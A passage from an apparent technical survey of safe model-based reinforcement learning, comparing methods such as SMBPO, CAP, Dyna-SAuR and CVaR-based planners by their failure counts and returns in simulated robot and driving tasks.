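The agent does not know the true dynamics, so the theorem behind SMBPO uses a model that predicts a set of possible next states for each action. Ordinarily, the value Q of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Thomas and colleagues define a worst-case version, the "Bellmin" operator, which assumes the least favourable next state in the set:

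Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over s′ of (max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)).

Each application of this rule shrinks the gap between any two value estimates to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated application converges to a single solution. If the model is calibrated, the true next state is always in the set, so the worst-case value of an action never exceeds its true value.

C was chosen so that the true value of a fatal action is below r_min/(1 − γ), and the action's worst-case value is therefore below this threshold too. If any action in a state has a worst-case value at or above the threshold, the action with the highest worst-case value must be safe. In unfamiliar states, the predicted sets are large and perhaps no action reaches the threshold, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem also covers only one decision at a time. A safe action leads to a safe state, but every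 worst-case value there may be below the threshold. A safety filter avoids this problem because it always has a backup plan from the previous step.

SMBPO's code trains an ensemble of neural networks and averages their predictions instead of taking the minimum, because Thomas and colleagues found that the minimum was probably too conservative and harmed exploration. The difference matters most when the networks disagree. Suppose four of five networks predict that braking late is worth 50, and the fifth predicts a crash, which is worth −11 when C = 0.11. The minimum is −11, so an agent that uses it brakes early, but the average is 37.8, and an agent that uses the average brakes late unless braking early is worth more. The experiments therefore tested a less cautious algorithm than the one in the theorem, with an ensemble that nobody had shown to be calibrated.

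### The same algorithm without the penalty

Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a running "half-cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. A robot earned reward for moving forward. It failed if it fell over or, for the cheetah, if its head touched the ground, and each failure ended the episode. The standard versions of three of these tasks also give a bonus for every step the robot stays upright. The researchers removed this bonus so that the reward would not already encode the safety requirement.

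The most informative comparison was with MBPO, the algorithm on which SMBPO builds, because MBPO is the same as SMBPO with C = 0. Over five random seeds per method, MBPO learned about as quickly as SMBPO but failed more often. An agent with C = 0 still has a reason to stay upright, since a fall ends the episode and forfeits all later reward. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding a penalty for agents that already had a reason to avoid falling.

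The researchers also fixed C at several values, and larger values led to substantially fewer failures and slower learning. The averaging in the code may explain part of this effect. In the example with five networks, raising C to 1.73 lowers the value of the predicted crash to −173 and the average from 37.8 to 5.4, so a single network that predicts a crash can change the decision.

SMBPO's returns were similar to or better than those of four model-free safety algorithms, and it had far fewer failures. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers tuned two shared safety settings for Recovery RL and reused them for the other three algorithms, following an earlier paper's procedure. Those three might have failed less often with better settings.

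### Adjusting caution during training

A formula for the penalty is of little use if nobody knows H or how far to trust the model. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent's own experience set the level of caution. Their algorithm, CAP, adds κu to the predicted cost of each action, where u measures the model's uncertainty. After each episode it updates κ by the rule

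κ ← max(0, κ + α(J − d)),

where J is the cost of the episode, d is the limit and α is a step size. An episode over the limit makes the agent more cautious and an episode under it makes the agent less so.

Ma and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states, a large enough penalty keeps every policy during training within the limit with high probability. For an action the agent has tried n times, the theorem sets

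u = √(|S| ln(4K|S||A|/δ) / (8n)),

with |S| states, |A| actions and K rounds of training. They tested CAP on 100 random 8 × 8 grids with four actions and 30 rounds. For δ = 0.05, the formula gives u ≈ 10.3/√n. By the end of training, the agent has tried each action in each state about 59 times on average, so u is about 1.3. But u is supposed to bound a distance between two probability distributions, which can never be more than 1, so even then the theorem provides no useful information. Ma and colleagues call the theoretical penalty too conservative to use and replace it with κ/√n.

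Ma and colleagues counted no violations in any of the 100 grids with the adaptive κ. An average of 10.2 of the 30 policies broke the limit without a penalty, and an average of 0.7 did with the best fixed κ. However, CAP's average return in the first round was higher than that of the best policy within the limit, so some of CAP's policies must have exceeded the limit. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, so the count of zero presumably leaves out the first round.

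They then tried CAP on two larger problems. In HalfCheetah, the cost was the robot's speed, and the limit was half the average speed of an unconstrained expert. In Car-Racing, where the agent sees an image of the track from above, each step with a skidding wheel had a cost of 1, and the limit was zero. The table gives the number of training episodes that exceeded the cost limit and the return at the end of training.

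| κ | HalfCheetah: violations in 100 episodes | HalfCheetah: return | Car-Racing: violations in 200 episodes | Car-Racing: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 1,588 | 184.0 | 26.9 |
| 0.1 | 70.0 | 1,774 | 149.0 | 35.4 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 1,093 | 30.3 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 0.0 | −37 | 52.0 | 1.0 |
| Adaptive | 1.7 | 1,456 | 93.3 | 21.7 |

In HalfCheetah, the adaptive penalty received a third more reward than the best violation-free setting, with fewer than two violations. In Car-Racing, almost half of the episodes included a skid. With κ fixed at 1, there were a third as many violations, but the car hardly learned to drive.

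The rule for κ helps explain the difference. When the limit is zero, J − d is never negative, so κ can rise but never fall, and the agent cannot use good episodes to find the right balance. CAP also becomes more cautious only after exceeding the limit, so it does not suit failures that must never happen.

### Safety Gym: changing only the planner

Many experiments use Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues introduced, or its successor, Safety Gymnasium. In the Goal tasks, a small robot has to reach a circle that moves to a new random place whenever the robot arrives. It must not enter hazard zones or touch vases. Each step in a hazard or in contact with a vase adds 1 to the failure count, and the episode continues. A robot that spends 50 steps in one hazard therefore adds 50, whereas a fall in the SMBPO experiments adds 1.

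In *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) used these tasks to isolate the effect of the planner. Their agent learns both the dynamics and which states violate the constraints. At each step, it plans with the cross-entropy method, which draws 500 random action sequences of eight steps each, picks the best 12, and draws the next 500 from a distribution fitted to those 12. After at most eight rounds, the robot carries out the first action of the best sequence found.

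The usual way to include safety is to subtract a large penalty from the reward of any sequence that violates a constraint. Near a hazard, this can steer the search toward unsafe plans. If only 4 of the 500 sequences are safe, the best 12 include 8 unsafe ones, and the next round concentrates on unsafe plans. The robust version discards all unsafe sequences if at least one sequence is safe, and it evaluates each sequence by the worst prediction in the ensemble. If no sequence is safe, it keeps the 12 with the lowest predicted cost.

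Liu and colleagues gave all planners the same learned models and counted violations over the first 10,000 training steps, averaged over three seeds.

| Task | Robust planner | Cross-entropy method with penalty | Random search with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, level 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point robot, level 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car robot, level 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car robot, level 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

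The robust planner committed 3 to 15 times fewer violations than the ordinary cross-entropy method and earned slightly less reward. The reduction was smallest in the harder point-robot task, where the robot still violated a constraint on more than 2% of steps. The experiments used only three seeds, but the robust planner had fewer violations in all four tasks.

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduced LAMBDA, a method for agents that see only camera images. LAMBDA samples several plausible versions of its learned model and simulates the same policy in each. It then uses the highest estimated return, an optimistic choice that encourages the agent to explore, and the highest estimated cost, which is pessimistic about safety. LAMBDA met the constraints in all six tasks of a standard Safety Gym selection and needed less experience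 than the algorithms it was compared with.

This kind of pessimism is mild. The illustration by As and colleagues uses five sampled models. If the true cost is another draw from the same distribution as the five estimates, it will be higher than all of them in one case out of six. LAMBDA also has to learn from experience which events are costly, so it cannot avoid them from the start.

*SafeDreamer* (2023) introduced an algorithm that plans in a learned model and adjusts the weight on cost as it learns. The algorithm was the first to bring the cost close to zero on Safety Gymnasium using only images as input. That result is for the final policy and does not show how many violations the agent caused while learning.

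### Safer steps or fewer steps

The total number of failures during training is the failure rate multiplied by the length of training. A dynamics model can reduce either one. In *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021), the model mainly shortened training. Their algorithm, CMBPO, runs the model-free algorithm CPO on a mixture of real and model-generated data. It stops model-generated rollouts once the accumulated disagreement among an ensemble of dynamics models reaches a set limit, and it uses more real data when the model is uncertain.

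The researchers measured the total cost each algorithm accumulated before it produced a policy that met the constraint and earned a set return. When a four-legged robot had to run without coming too close to walls it could knock over, CMBPO accumulated a cost of 18,000, compared with 385,000 to 527,000 for three model-free algorithms. When the same robot had to run in a circle inside a corridor, CMBPO accumulated 107,000 and the model-free algorithms at least 1.5 million. The gap was smaller for a cheetah running behind a moving obstacle, where CMBPO accumulated 58,000 and CPO 100,000.

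CMBPO kept to the constraint slightly less well during training than the model-free algorithms, but its total was lower because it needed ten to twenty times fewer samples. Zanger and colleagues ran it with four seeds and the other algorithms with two, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but a twentyfold difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

In HalfCheetah, CAP had both a lower violation rate and a shorter training run than PPO-Lagrangian, a model-free constrained algorithm. CAP's return after 100 episodes was about the same as PPO-Lagrangian's after 1,000, and its violation rate was 1.7%, compared with 10.8%. PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, another model-free constrained algorithm, had 108 and 203 violations after 1,000 episodes. They had none after 100, because their robots had not yet learned to run fast enough to break the speed limit, so a count taken then would have favoured the algorithms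 that had learned the least. Similarly, PPO-Lagrangian had only slightly more violations than CAP in Car-Racing, but it had learned to keep the car stationary.

### Looking far enough ahead

The need to look ahead is hard to isolate on a complicated robot, so Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, built a simple task in which a puck must reach a target without entering a forbidden area. The puck's top speed is 0.025 units per step. In one version it can brake by 0.025 per step, so it can stop from top speed in one step. In the other it can brake by only 0.002 per step, so stopping takes 13 steps.

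In the MBHI method, a person first labels states as catastrophic or not, and an ensemble of networks learns to imitate these labels. Before each action, the agent simulates its policy for several steps in the learned dynamics model. If the networks predict a catastrophe anywhere on the simulated trajectory, a planner chooses a different action. The main comparison was with HIRL, an earlier method that also learns from human labels but checks only the action about to be taken.

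HIRL prevented catastrophes reliably only when the puck could stop at once, while MBHI had almost none whether or not it could. Once MBHI's rollout was long enough, making it longer hardly changed the number of catastrophes, as the theory of irrecoverable states predicts. MBHI also did better than HIRL in three other tasks, with a robot arm and a four-legged robot. Unlike HIRL, however, MBHI also explores actively and penalises the agent for approaching danger, so the contrast between the two versions of the puck task is better evidence for the value of looking ahead than the overall difference between the methods.

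Dyna-SAuR, the 2026 algorithm from Eisele and colleagues, also looks ahead but needs no human labels, only a definition of failure and some initial data. It learns a safety filter that must keep the system away from both failures and regions where the dynamics model is uncertain. The filter trains entirely in imagined rollouts. It receives a reward of 1 for every step that avoids both, and −100 for a step that doesn't, which also ends the rollout. For each state, the filter outputs a boundary between permitted and forbidden actions. If the control policy proposes a forbidden action, the system executes the nearest permitted one.

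A filter could avoid all failures by forbidding almost everything, so Eisele and colleagues penalize restrictiveness. The control policy then learns in the real environment (here, the simulator) with the filter in place. After 40,000 steps, the algorithm updates the dynamics model with the new data, expands the familiar region, and trains a new filter and control policy from scratch.

The researchers ran ten seeds on two tasks. In the first, a cart had to move to a target while balancing a pole. In the second, a two-legged walker with 17 state variables had to walk as fast as possible without falling. Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures than any of the three other methods. Among the safety methods, its return was the highest on the cart task and about equal to PPO-Lagrangian's on the walker. Infoprop-Dyna, a model-based algorithm that ignores safety, had a higher return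 on both tasks, so Dyna-SAuR gave up some return to reduce failures.

On the walker, the return was good but stopped improving, and the familiar region grew much less than on the cart. Eisele and colleagues regard exploration in systems with many variables as a limitation of the method. They removed parts of the filter's training one at a time. Real failures increased when the training no longer included starts from states shortly before earlier imagined failures.

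### Failures before the count begins

Dyna-SAuR's low failure count excludes any failures while its initial data were collected, which took 30,000 steps on the cart task and 4 million on the walker. Episodes last at most 500 steps, so the walker data span at least 8,000 episodes. They contain as many steps as 100 rounds of the algorithm's own training. A stabilising controller collected the data for both tasks, but the researchers added noise and replaced every second action with a random one. They do not report how often the system failed during collection. The walker's controller was a partly trained reinforcement learning agent, which probably fell many times before it could balance.

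The comparison between methods is still reasonably fair, because Infoprop-Dyna received the same initial data and the other two methods trained for the same number of steps before the researchers began counting failures. But the hundredfold reduction covers only failures after that point, and the total for the whole process is unknown. Someone who wanted to train a real walker this way would need a safe source of data for the first 4 million steps.

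Other experiments start from less data, but what they count also varies.

| Method | What the researchers count | Experience at the start |
|---|---|---|
| SMBPO | Falls, each of which ends the episode | Random actions |
| CAP | Episodes over the cost limit | 1,000 random steps in HalfCheetah, 5,000 in Car-Racing |
| Robust cross-entropy method | Steps in violation | 5,000 random steps |
| CMBPO | Total cost until a policy meets the constraint and earns a set return | A small sample from an untrained policy |
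| MBHI | Catastrophes, each of which ends the episode | Three to five hours of human labelling |
| Dyna-SAuR | Failures | 30,000 or 4 million steps with a noisy controller |

Three hours of labelling for MBHI, at about a tenth of a second per label, is roughly 108,000 labels. The labelling phase was deliberately dangerous. To collect enough catastrophes in that time, Xu and colleagues sometimes started the agent next to the obstacle and withheld the penalty for hitting it, so that the agent would not learn to stay away too soon. They suggest using records of past accidents instead, which would avoid new ones but is possible only where such records exist.

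Random actions at the start can also cause failures, especially in a robot that has to balance. Liu and colleagues accept that violations early in training are unavoidable for an agent without prior knowledge. Their example is a robot that damages some tomatoes while learning to pick them. Where early failures would be dangerous, they propose first training on historical data or in a simulator.

### Cause and effect in a simulator

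A simulator lets researchers repeat an experiment under the same conditions and change one thing, such as the planner or the size of the penalty. If the difference in failures is large compared with the variation between seeds, the change caused it. Three to ten seeds are enough to detect large effects but give little information about rare failures. If two methods differ in more than one way, the comparison can't isolate the cause. Dyna-SAuR and Infoprop-Dyna, for example, train the control policy with different algorithms, so the filter may not account for the whole difference between them.

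Conditions in simulation are also easier than on most real machines. The designer decides exactly what counts as a failure, and the simulator detects each one without error. Thomas and colleagues removed contact forces from the ant's and humanoid's observations because they are hard to model. Liu and colleagues replaced Safety Gym's simulated distance sensors with the exact relative positions of objects and left out some noisy readings. Zanger and colleagues attribute CMBPO's poor performance in preliminary Safety Gym tests partly to the agent's incomplete view of its surroundings.

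In these experiments, a simulated robot counts as having fallen when its torso drops below a set height or tilts too far. The friction of the ground never changes, and the robot starts the next episode undamaged, with the same dynamics. A real robot may bend a joint in its first fall, which would make its learned model inaccurate.

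## Risk-averse and risk-neutral objectives compared

SMBPO and MBPO differ only in their penalty for failure. Both maximise average return, so good returns in ordinary episodes can outweigh a rare disaster. A risk-averse objective gives bad or uncertain outcomes more weight. An agent with a dynamics model can compute such an objective because its imagined rollouts give a range of possible returns as well as a mean.

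Suppose an agent chooses between two actions. Action A returns 10 in 99% of cases but crashes in the other 1%, for a return of −200. Action B always returns 7. The mean return of A is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 7.9, so a risk-neutral agent chooses A and crashes about once every hundred choices.

### Four risk-averse objectives

A variance penalty subtracts λ times the variance of the return R from its expected value. The variance of A is about 437, so λ = 0.01 lowers its score to 3.5 and the agent prefers B. The penalty also penalizes variance from unusually high returns. An action that returns 10 in 99% of cases and 220 in the other 1% has the same variance as A. With λ = 0.02, it scores 3.4, below B, although it never returns less than 10.

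Entropic risk averages an exponential of the loss, so large losses count far more than small ones. When its parameter θ is very small, it is close to the mean return minus θ/2 times the variance. With θ = 0.1, A already scores −154, close to the full penalty for a crash.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. The worst 5% of A's outcomes are the 1% that crash and another 4% that return 10, so the CVaR is (0.01 × (−200) + 0.04 × 10)/0.05 = −32. A larger α includes more good outcomes in the average, and when α is above 70%, A has the higher CVaR as well as the higher mean.

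The worst case over an ensemble is the lowest mean return that any model predicts. If four of five networks predict a 1% chance of a crash and the fifth predicts 2%, the lowest mean for A is 5.8, so the agent chooses B.

| Objective | Formula | A, crash in the model | A, no crash in the model | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | E[R] | 7.9 | 10 | 7 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.01 | E[R] − λVar(R) | 3.5 | 10 | 7 |
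| Entropic risk, θ = 0.01 | −(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θR)] | 3.1 | 10 | 7 |
| CVaR, α = 5% | mean of the worst fraction α of R | −32 | 10 | 7 |
| Worst of five models | minimum over i of Eᵢ[R] | 5.8 | 10 | 7 |

A risk measure can only reweight outcomes to which the model assigns nonzero probability. If the data contain no crash and the model therefore predicts that A always returns 10, A is optimal under every objective. A hundred attempts at A have a 37% chance of including no crash.

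### Which uncertainty each objective responds to

The mean-based formulas above do not distinguish between sources of spread in returns. If an agent computes variance, entropic risk or CVaR from a single network's predictions, it responds only to aleatoric uncertainty. If it pools the predictions of an ensemble, it also responds to epistemic uncertainty. Suppose four of five networks predict no crash and the fifth predicts a 5% chance of one. The pooled chance is 1%, as in the original example, and the CVaR is again −32.

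Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, derive a formula for a simple case. Each network predicts the next state with noise of standard deviation σ_A, and the networks' average predictions differ from one another with standard deviation σ_E. If the value of the next state changes linearly, with slope K, its CVaR is

V − c|K|√(σ_A² + σ_E²),

where V is the value at the average prediction and c depends only on α. For the worst 5%, c is 2.06. With K = 1, noise of 3 and disagreement of 4 lower the value by 10.3, and so do noise of 4 and disagreement of 3.

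Taking the worst case over an ensemble accounts only for epistemic uncertainty. If all five networks agree that A crashes 1% of the time, the lowest mean is 7.9 and the agent chooses A. In his thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) calls this approach natural when the agent runs the same policy many times, because random losses then average out. Minutes lost on a delivery route do average out, but the loss from a crash that destroys the robot does not.

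A disagreement penalty also targets epistemic uncertainty. The penalty is proportional to the variance between the networks' next-state predictions, whether or not those states affect the return.

### Risk over the whole episode and at each step

CVaR can apply to the total return of an episode or to every step in turn. The step-by-step version, called nested or dynamic CVaR, defines the value of a state as

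V(s) = r + γ CVaR[V(s′)],

so the agent looks at the worst fraction of next states, then at the worst fraction of the states after those, and so on.

Nested CVaR can be much more conservative than the CVaR of total cost. Suppose a robot takes ten steps, each with an independent 10% chance of incurring a cost of 10. The average total cost over the worst 10% of episodes is about 28. Nested CVaR at 10% is 100, the total cost when every step incurs a loss, which happens in one episode in ten billion. Even with a mild setting of α = 0.9 at each step, nested CVaR can weight a 100-step trajectory as if it were up to 38,000 times as likely as the model predicts.

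CVaR of the whole return is easier to interpret but harder to optimise, because the best action depends on the reward collected so far. An equivalent formula shows why:

CVaR(R) = maximum over η of { η − E[max(0, η − R)]/α }.

At the best value of η, only shortfalls below η count. An agent that has already collected far more than η can accept a gamble that it should refuse if it has collected nothing. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) handles this by adding a running total to the state, and its method finds policies for all risk levels in one run.

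The experiment used a grid where a robot receives a penalty of 1 per step for fuel and 10 for entering a crater, and sometimes moves in the wrong direction. Each policy had ten seeds and 10,000 episodes. As α fell from 100% to 1%, the robot entered fewer craters, and at around 50–60% it switched from a corridor near the craters to a longer, safer route.

An agent that optimizes entropic risk doesn't need to keep a running total of its rewards, at least when rewards are not discounted. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the agent can compute the entropic risk of the whole return one step at a time.

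### What a fair comparison requires

A difference in failures can be attributed to the objective only if the model, planner and data are the same. This is straightforward when all the data come from a fixed dataset. When agents learn as they act, risk-averse and risk-neutral agents soon collect different data, so only their first decisions are strictly comparable.

Researchers also need to report failures alongside return. A robot can avoid falling by standing still, so a low failure rate doesn't show that it does its task. An agent can also improve its worst returns by finishing slow episodes faster, without preventing any crashes. Results at one risk level are not enough, because if a cautious agent fails less but gets a lower return, a risk-neutral agent with a slightly larger failure penalty might do equally well. Only the whole curve of failures against return can show whether it does.

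Choosing the risk level can also cause failures. If researchers try six levels in the real environment and keep the best, the method's failure count should include the failures under the other five.

Finally, the task must be one where the two objectives favor different actions. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) uses five benchmarks in which the action with the best mean differs from the action with the best CVaR. One benchmark is a maze with a short route past a guard and a longer, safe route. The paper counts disasters, such as bankruptcies and cliff falls, separately from the return.

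*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) compares two planners that use the same model and simulated futures. One scores each plan by its mean time to the goal over eight futures, and the other by the mean of the worst two. This isolates the effect of the objective well, but eight futures are too few for rare events. The 1% crash in the example would be missing from all eight 92% of the time, and minimizing CVaR would then lead to A.

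### Penalties for disagreement and for predicted catastrophes

Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, come close to changing only the objective. They start from PETS, an algorithm that plans with the cross-entropy method in an ensemble of neural networks. Their planner scores an action sequence by

predicted return − βω,

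where ω is the variance of the predicted states, averaged over the steps and state variables. Predictions further ahead naturally vary more, so the planner divides each variance by its usual size at that step. With β = 0, the algorithm is PETS.

The experiment used four networks trained on random cart-pole data, from which every transition with the pole leaning more than 6° to one side had been deleted. The networks were fixed after training. Over three seeds, the penalty reduced both the time the pole spent in the deleted region and the return. This shows that the penalty keeps an agent near its data, but it does not measure safety, because leaning 6° to one side is no more dangerous than leaning 6° to the other.

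Unfamiliar states may not be dangerous ones. For example, a robot's dynamics model may be accurate near a wall and unreliable in an empty corner. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) studies this in a simulated arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, using one planner with four kinds of dynamics model trained on the same 200 episodes. It concludes that model uncertainty fails as a risk signal. Setting aside the risk term, using an ensemble did not guarantee safety either, as the planner collided in 38% of cases with an ensemble of three networks and in 12% with a single recurrent model.

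*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) compares two risk-averse objectives with the mean. Its method, CARL, first trains an agent in simulated variants of a task, where failures do no harm. The agent then has to adapt to an unfamiliar variant, such as a car up to twice as wide as any it has driven.

One version of CARL scores a plan by the worst half of its predicted returns. The other uses the mean return but subtracts a very large penalty for predicted catastrophes. At each step, the penalty is proportional to the number of networks in the ensemble that predict a catastrophe with more than 50% probability. This objective responds to disagreement among the networks about whether a catastrophe is likely, but not to a small chance of catastrophe that they all predict. If all the networks correctly predicted a 1% chance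 of a crash after action A, there would be no penalty and the agent would choose A.

The control was the same model-based planner with the same pretraining, maximising the mean. Over ten seeds, the results were as follows:

- **Car with a width of 0.20, after training on widths of 0.05 to 0.10.** The catastrophe penalty led to far fewer collisions than the other objectives, which caused one in nearly every episode. Only the agent with this penalty managed to complete the turn.
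- **Half-cheetah with a disabled front foot.** The catastrophe penalty gave a return of about 1,400 and the fewest failures. The mean gave nearly 1,200 and the worst-half objective 750.
- **Robot hand rotating two balls.** The catastrophe penalty led to fewer drops than the mean for all six ball sizes, and the worst-half objective led to more.
- **Cart with a pole of length 2.5, after training on lengths of 0.4 to 0.8.** Nearly every episode ended in failure under every objective, though both risk-averse versions kept the pole up for longer.

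On familiar cars and poles, the agent with the catastrophe penalty earned slightly less reward than the risk-neutral one. When Zhang and colleagues made the agent more cautious by lowering the voting threshold to 25%, the car often did not turn, and it sometimes hit a different road edge instead.

The catastrophe penalty clearly worked, but it used labels for dangerous states that the risk-neutral planner never received, so the comparison changed the information as well as the objective. The worst-half objective used no such labels, and its results were mixed. A separate test made a cleaner comparison by giving planners with and without the penalty identical networks and the same starting point. The penalised planner drove more slowly and took a wider turn, while the other clipped the corner.

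### CVaR with a correct prior

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) gives the agent a prior belief over possible environments, which it updates as it acts. The paper's algorithm, RA-BAMCP, searches a tree of future actions and observations for the plan whose total return has the best CVaR. With α = 100%, it is equivalent to BAMCP, an existing algorithm that maximises the mean return.

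In a betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet six times, with an unknown chance of winning. In a driving task, it receives 80 for reaching its destination, minus the travel time, on roads whose speeds it does not know. Each agent ran for 2,000 episodes.

| Task | Objective | Mean of worst 3% | Mean of worst 20% | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | Mean | 0.0 | 17.1 | 59.4 |
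| Betting | CVaR, 20% | 0.0 | 20.1 | 46.8 |
| Betting | CVaR, 3% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Driving | Mean | 5.6 | 21.5 | 50.2 |
| Driving | CVaR, 20% | 18.9 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| Driving | CVaR, 3% | 23.5 | 25.4 | 29.6 |

In the driving task, CVaR at 3% raised the worst returns fourfold and cut the mean by about 40%. In the betting game, the difference at 20% was only about two standard errors, and at 3% the agent protected its money by hardly ever betting.

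The betting game also shows how much the treatment of epistemic uncertainty matters. A comparison method maximised the same CVaR at 3% but replaced the prior with its average, a 91% chance of winning each bet. Its worst 3% of episodes ended with nothing. The chance of losing three bets in a row is 0.08% under the average but 3.5% under the full prior, because a player who loses once has probably met an unfavourable game and will keep losing. Averaging hides this risk for the same reason it hides the permanently locked door in Moldovan and Abbeel's work.

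In these experiments, the researchers drew every real environment from the agent's own prior, so the prior was correct by construction. The theory behind the algorithm is also in doubt, though this does not affect the measured returns. The theory extends a 2015 method by Chow and colleagues for breaking CVaR into steps, and Muni and colleagues cite two later papers showing that this method does not recover the best policy.

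### CVaR with a fixed dataset

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes's 1R2R algorithm learns from recorded data without further exploration. It applies nested CVaR inside the imagined rollouts. At each step, it draws ten possible next states from an ensemble and continues from one of those with the lowest value. With α = 0.5, for instance, it picks at random among the lowest five. The control is the same algorithm without this bias toward low-value states.

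In one task, the agent must exchange a sum of money before a deadline while the exchange rate fluctuates. The risk-averse bias raised the mean of the worst 10% of returns from 31.4 to 64.0 but lowered the overall mean from 99.7 to 78.8. A version with one network instead of an ensemble averaged 61.3 on the worst 10%, so most of the gain came from aversion to randomness in the exchange rate.

In a simulated HIV treatment task, the risk-averse objective raised the mean of the worst 10% from the control's 41.2 to 53.9 and the overall mean from 56.7 to 73.5. Part of the gap arose because some of the control's training runs had become unstable. The control also diverged or did worse on many deterministic robot tasks. Those tasks have no random outcomes to guard against, so risk aversion probably helped by keeping the policy away from states whose value the model overestimated.

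Rigter and colleagues then added random pushes to two simulated walking robots and compared 1R2R with the control on 12 datasets. The control diverged on three. On eight of the other nine, 1R2R had a higher worst-10% return than the control, though sometimes only slightly.

1R2R optimises nested CVaR, but the researchers evaluated it by the CVaR of the whole return because they found nested risk hard to interpret. For each dataset, they chose the rollout length and α from six combinations by testing the resulting policies in the environment. This is harmless in a simulator, but in a clinic it would mean trying several treatment policies on patients, which learning from recorded data is meant to avoid. The researchers report returns but not falls, so the number of failures is unknown.

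### RACER's driving trials

*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) has no dynamics model, but it is a useful comparison because it reports failures throughout training. An ensemble of networks predicts the whole distribution of future returns, and the policy maximises the mean of the worst part of the pooled distribution (its conditional value at risk, or CVaR). The car's speed limit starts low and rises only when the predicted CVaR at higher speeds is good enough. In one simulated rollover, only one network in the ensemble predicted the danger, so the mean prediction stayed high while the CVaR fell sharply.

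Each method trained for 250,000 steps in simulation, with five seeds. The table gives the average number of failures during training and the final speed in m/s. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is risk-neutral. WCSAC maximises CVaR but assumes that returns follow a normal distribution.

| Method | Flat ground: rollovers | Speed | Bumpy ground: rollovers | Speed | Half-cheetah: failures | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
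| SAC | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 | 152 | 7.67 |
| WCSAC | 253 | 2.33 | 445 | 3.85 | 14 | 0.03 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 | 11 | 9.61 |
| RACER without the speed limit | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 | 26 | 9.35 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 | 23 | 9.49 |

RACER reduced rollovers by about three quarters and was faster than SAC. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that fewer crashes may have let the networks learn ordinary driving more accurately. A CVaR objective is not enough by itself, however. WCSAC uses one, but its training was unstable, it rolled over more often than SAC on bumpy ground, and its half-cheetah avoided failure by barely moving.

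Stachowicz and Levine also varied the risk level. Concentrating on roughly the worst 10% of returns gave higher speed and far fewer failures than the risk-neutral setting, but concentrating on the worst 5% or less reduced performance sharply.

On a real one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car, RACER had two failures during training, neither above 2 m/s. The risk-neutral system had four, two of them above 2 m/s. RACER's final speed was 3.32 m/s, compared with 2.92 m/s for the risk-neutral system. The failure counts are too small to prove much, because if both systems had the same failure rate, six failures would split at least this favourably for RACER about a third of the time.

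In each state, RACER's policy considers only the return still to come, not the return already collected, so its objective is not quite the CVaR of the whole episode. Muni and colleagues cite a proof that algorithms that use return distributions in this way optimise neither the nested nor the whole-episode CVaR. This affects what the policy is optimal for, but not the failure counts.

### How the studies measure up

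| Study | Differences besides the objective | Failures reported | Failures not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radic Webster and Flach | None | No, only time in unfamiliar states | Any in the random data |
| Zhang and colleagues, CARL | Safety labels, and data collected after the first episode | Catastrophes during adaptation | Catastrophes in pretraining |
| Rigter and colleagues, RA-BAMCP | Computing time | No, only returns | None, because the prior is given |
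| Rigter and colleagues, 1R2R | None | No, only returns | Those in the dataset and in tests of other settings |
| Stachowicz and Levine, varying RACER's risk level | Speed limit, which uses the same risk level | Failures throughout training | Those at risk levels tried and rejected |
| Muni and colleagues | None | Crater entries | Those while learning without a model |

No study with a learned dynamics model meets every condition. The studies with the cleanest comparisons mostly measure returns. CARL and RACER count failures during learning, but they change something besides the objective. Muni and colleagues trace the whole trade-off, but only on a small grid, and one of their two algorithms is given the exact dynamics. Together, the experiments provide good evidence that a risk-averse objective improves the worst returns when the model represents the danger, but weaker evidence that it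 prevents failures when the agent has to learn about the danger.

*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) comes closer to a fair test by reporting both cost and dangerous encounters. It compares planners that know the dynamics but have an incomplete view of the state. In all four environments, planners that used the CVaR of each step's cost did better on both measures than planners that used its mean. However, when a robot had to push an object past an obstacle to reach its goal, a risk level of 10% made it take a detour or give up. With less extreme levels, the robot completed more tasks but had more collisions. An automatic search tuned each planner separately, using 500 trial episodes per environment. This tuning makes the comparison fair but would be expensive on a real machine.

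### When the data contain no crash

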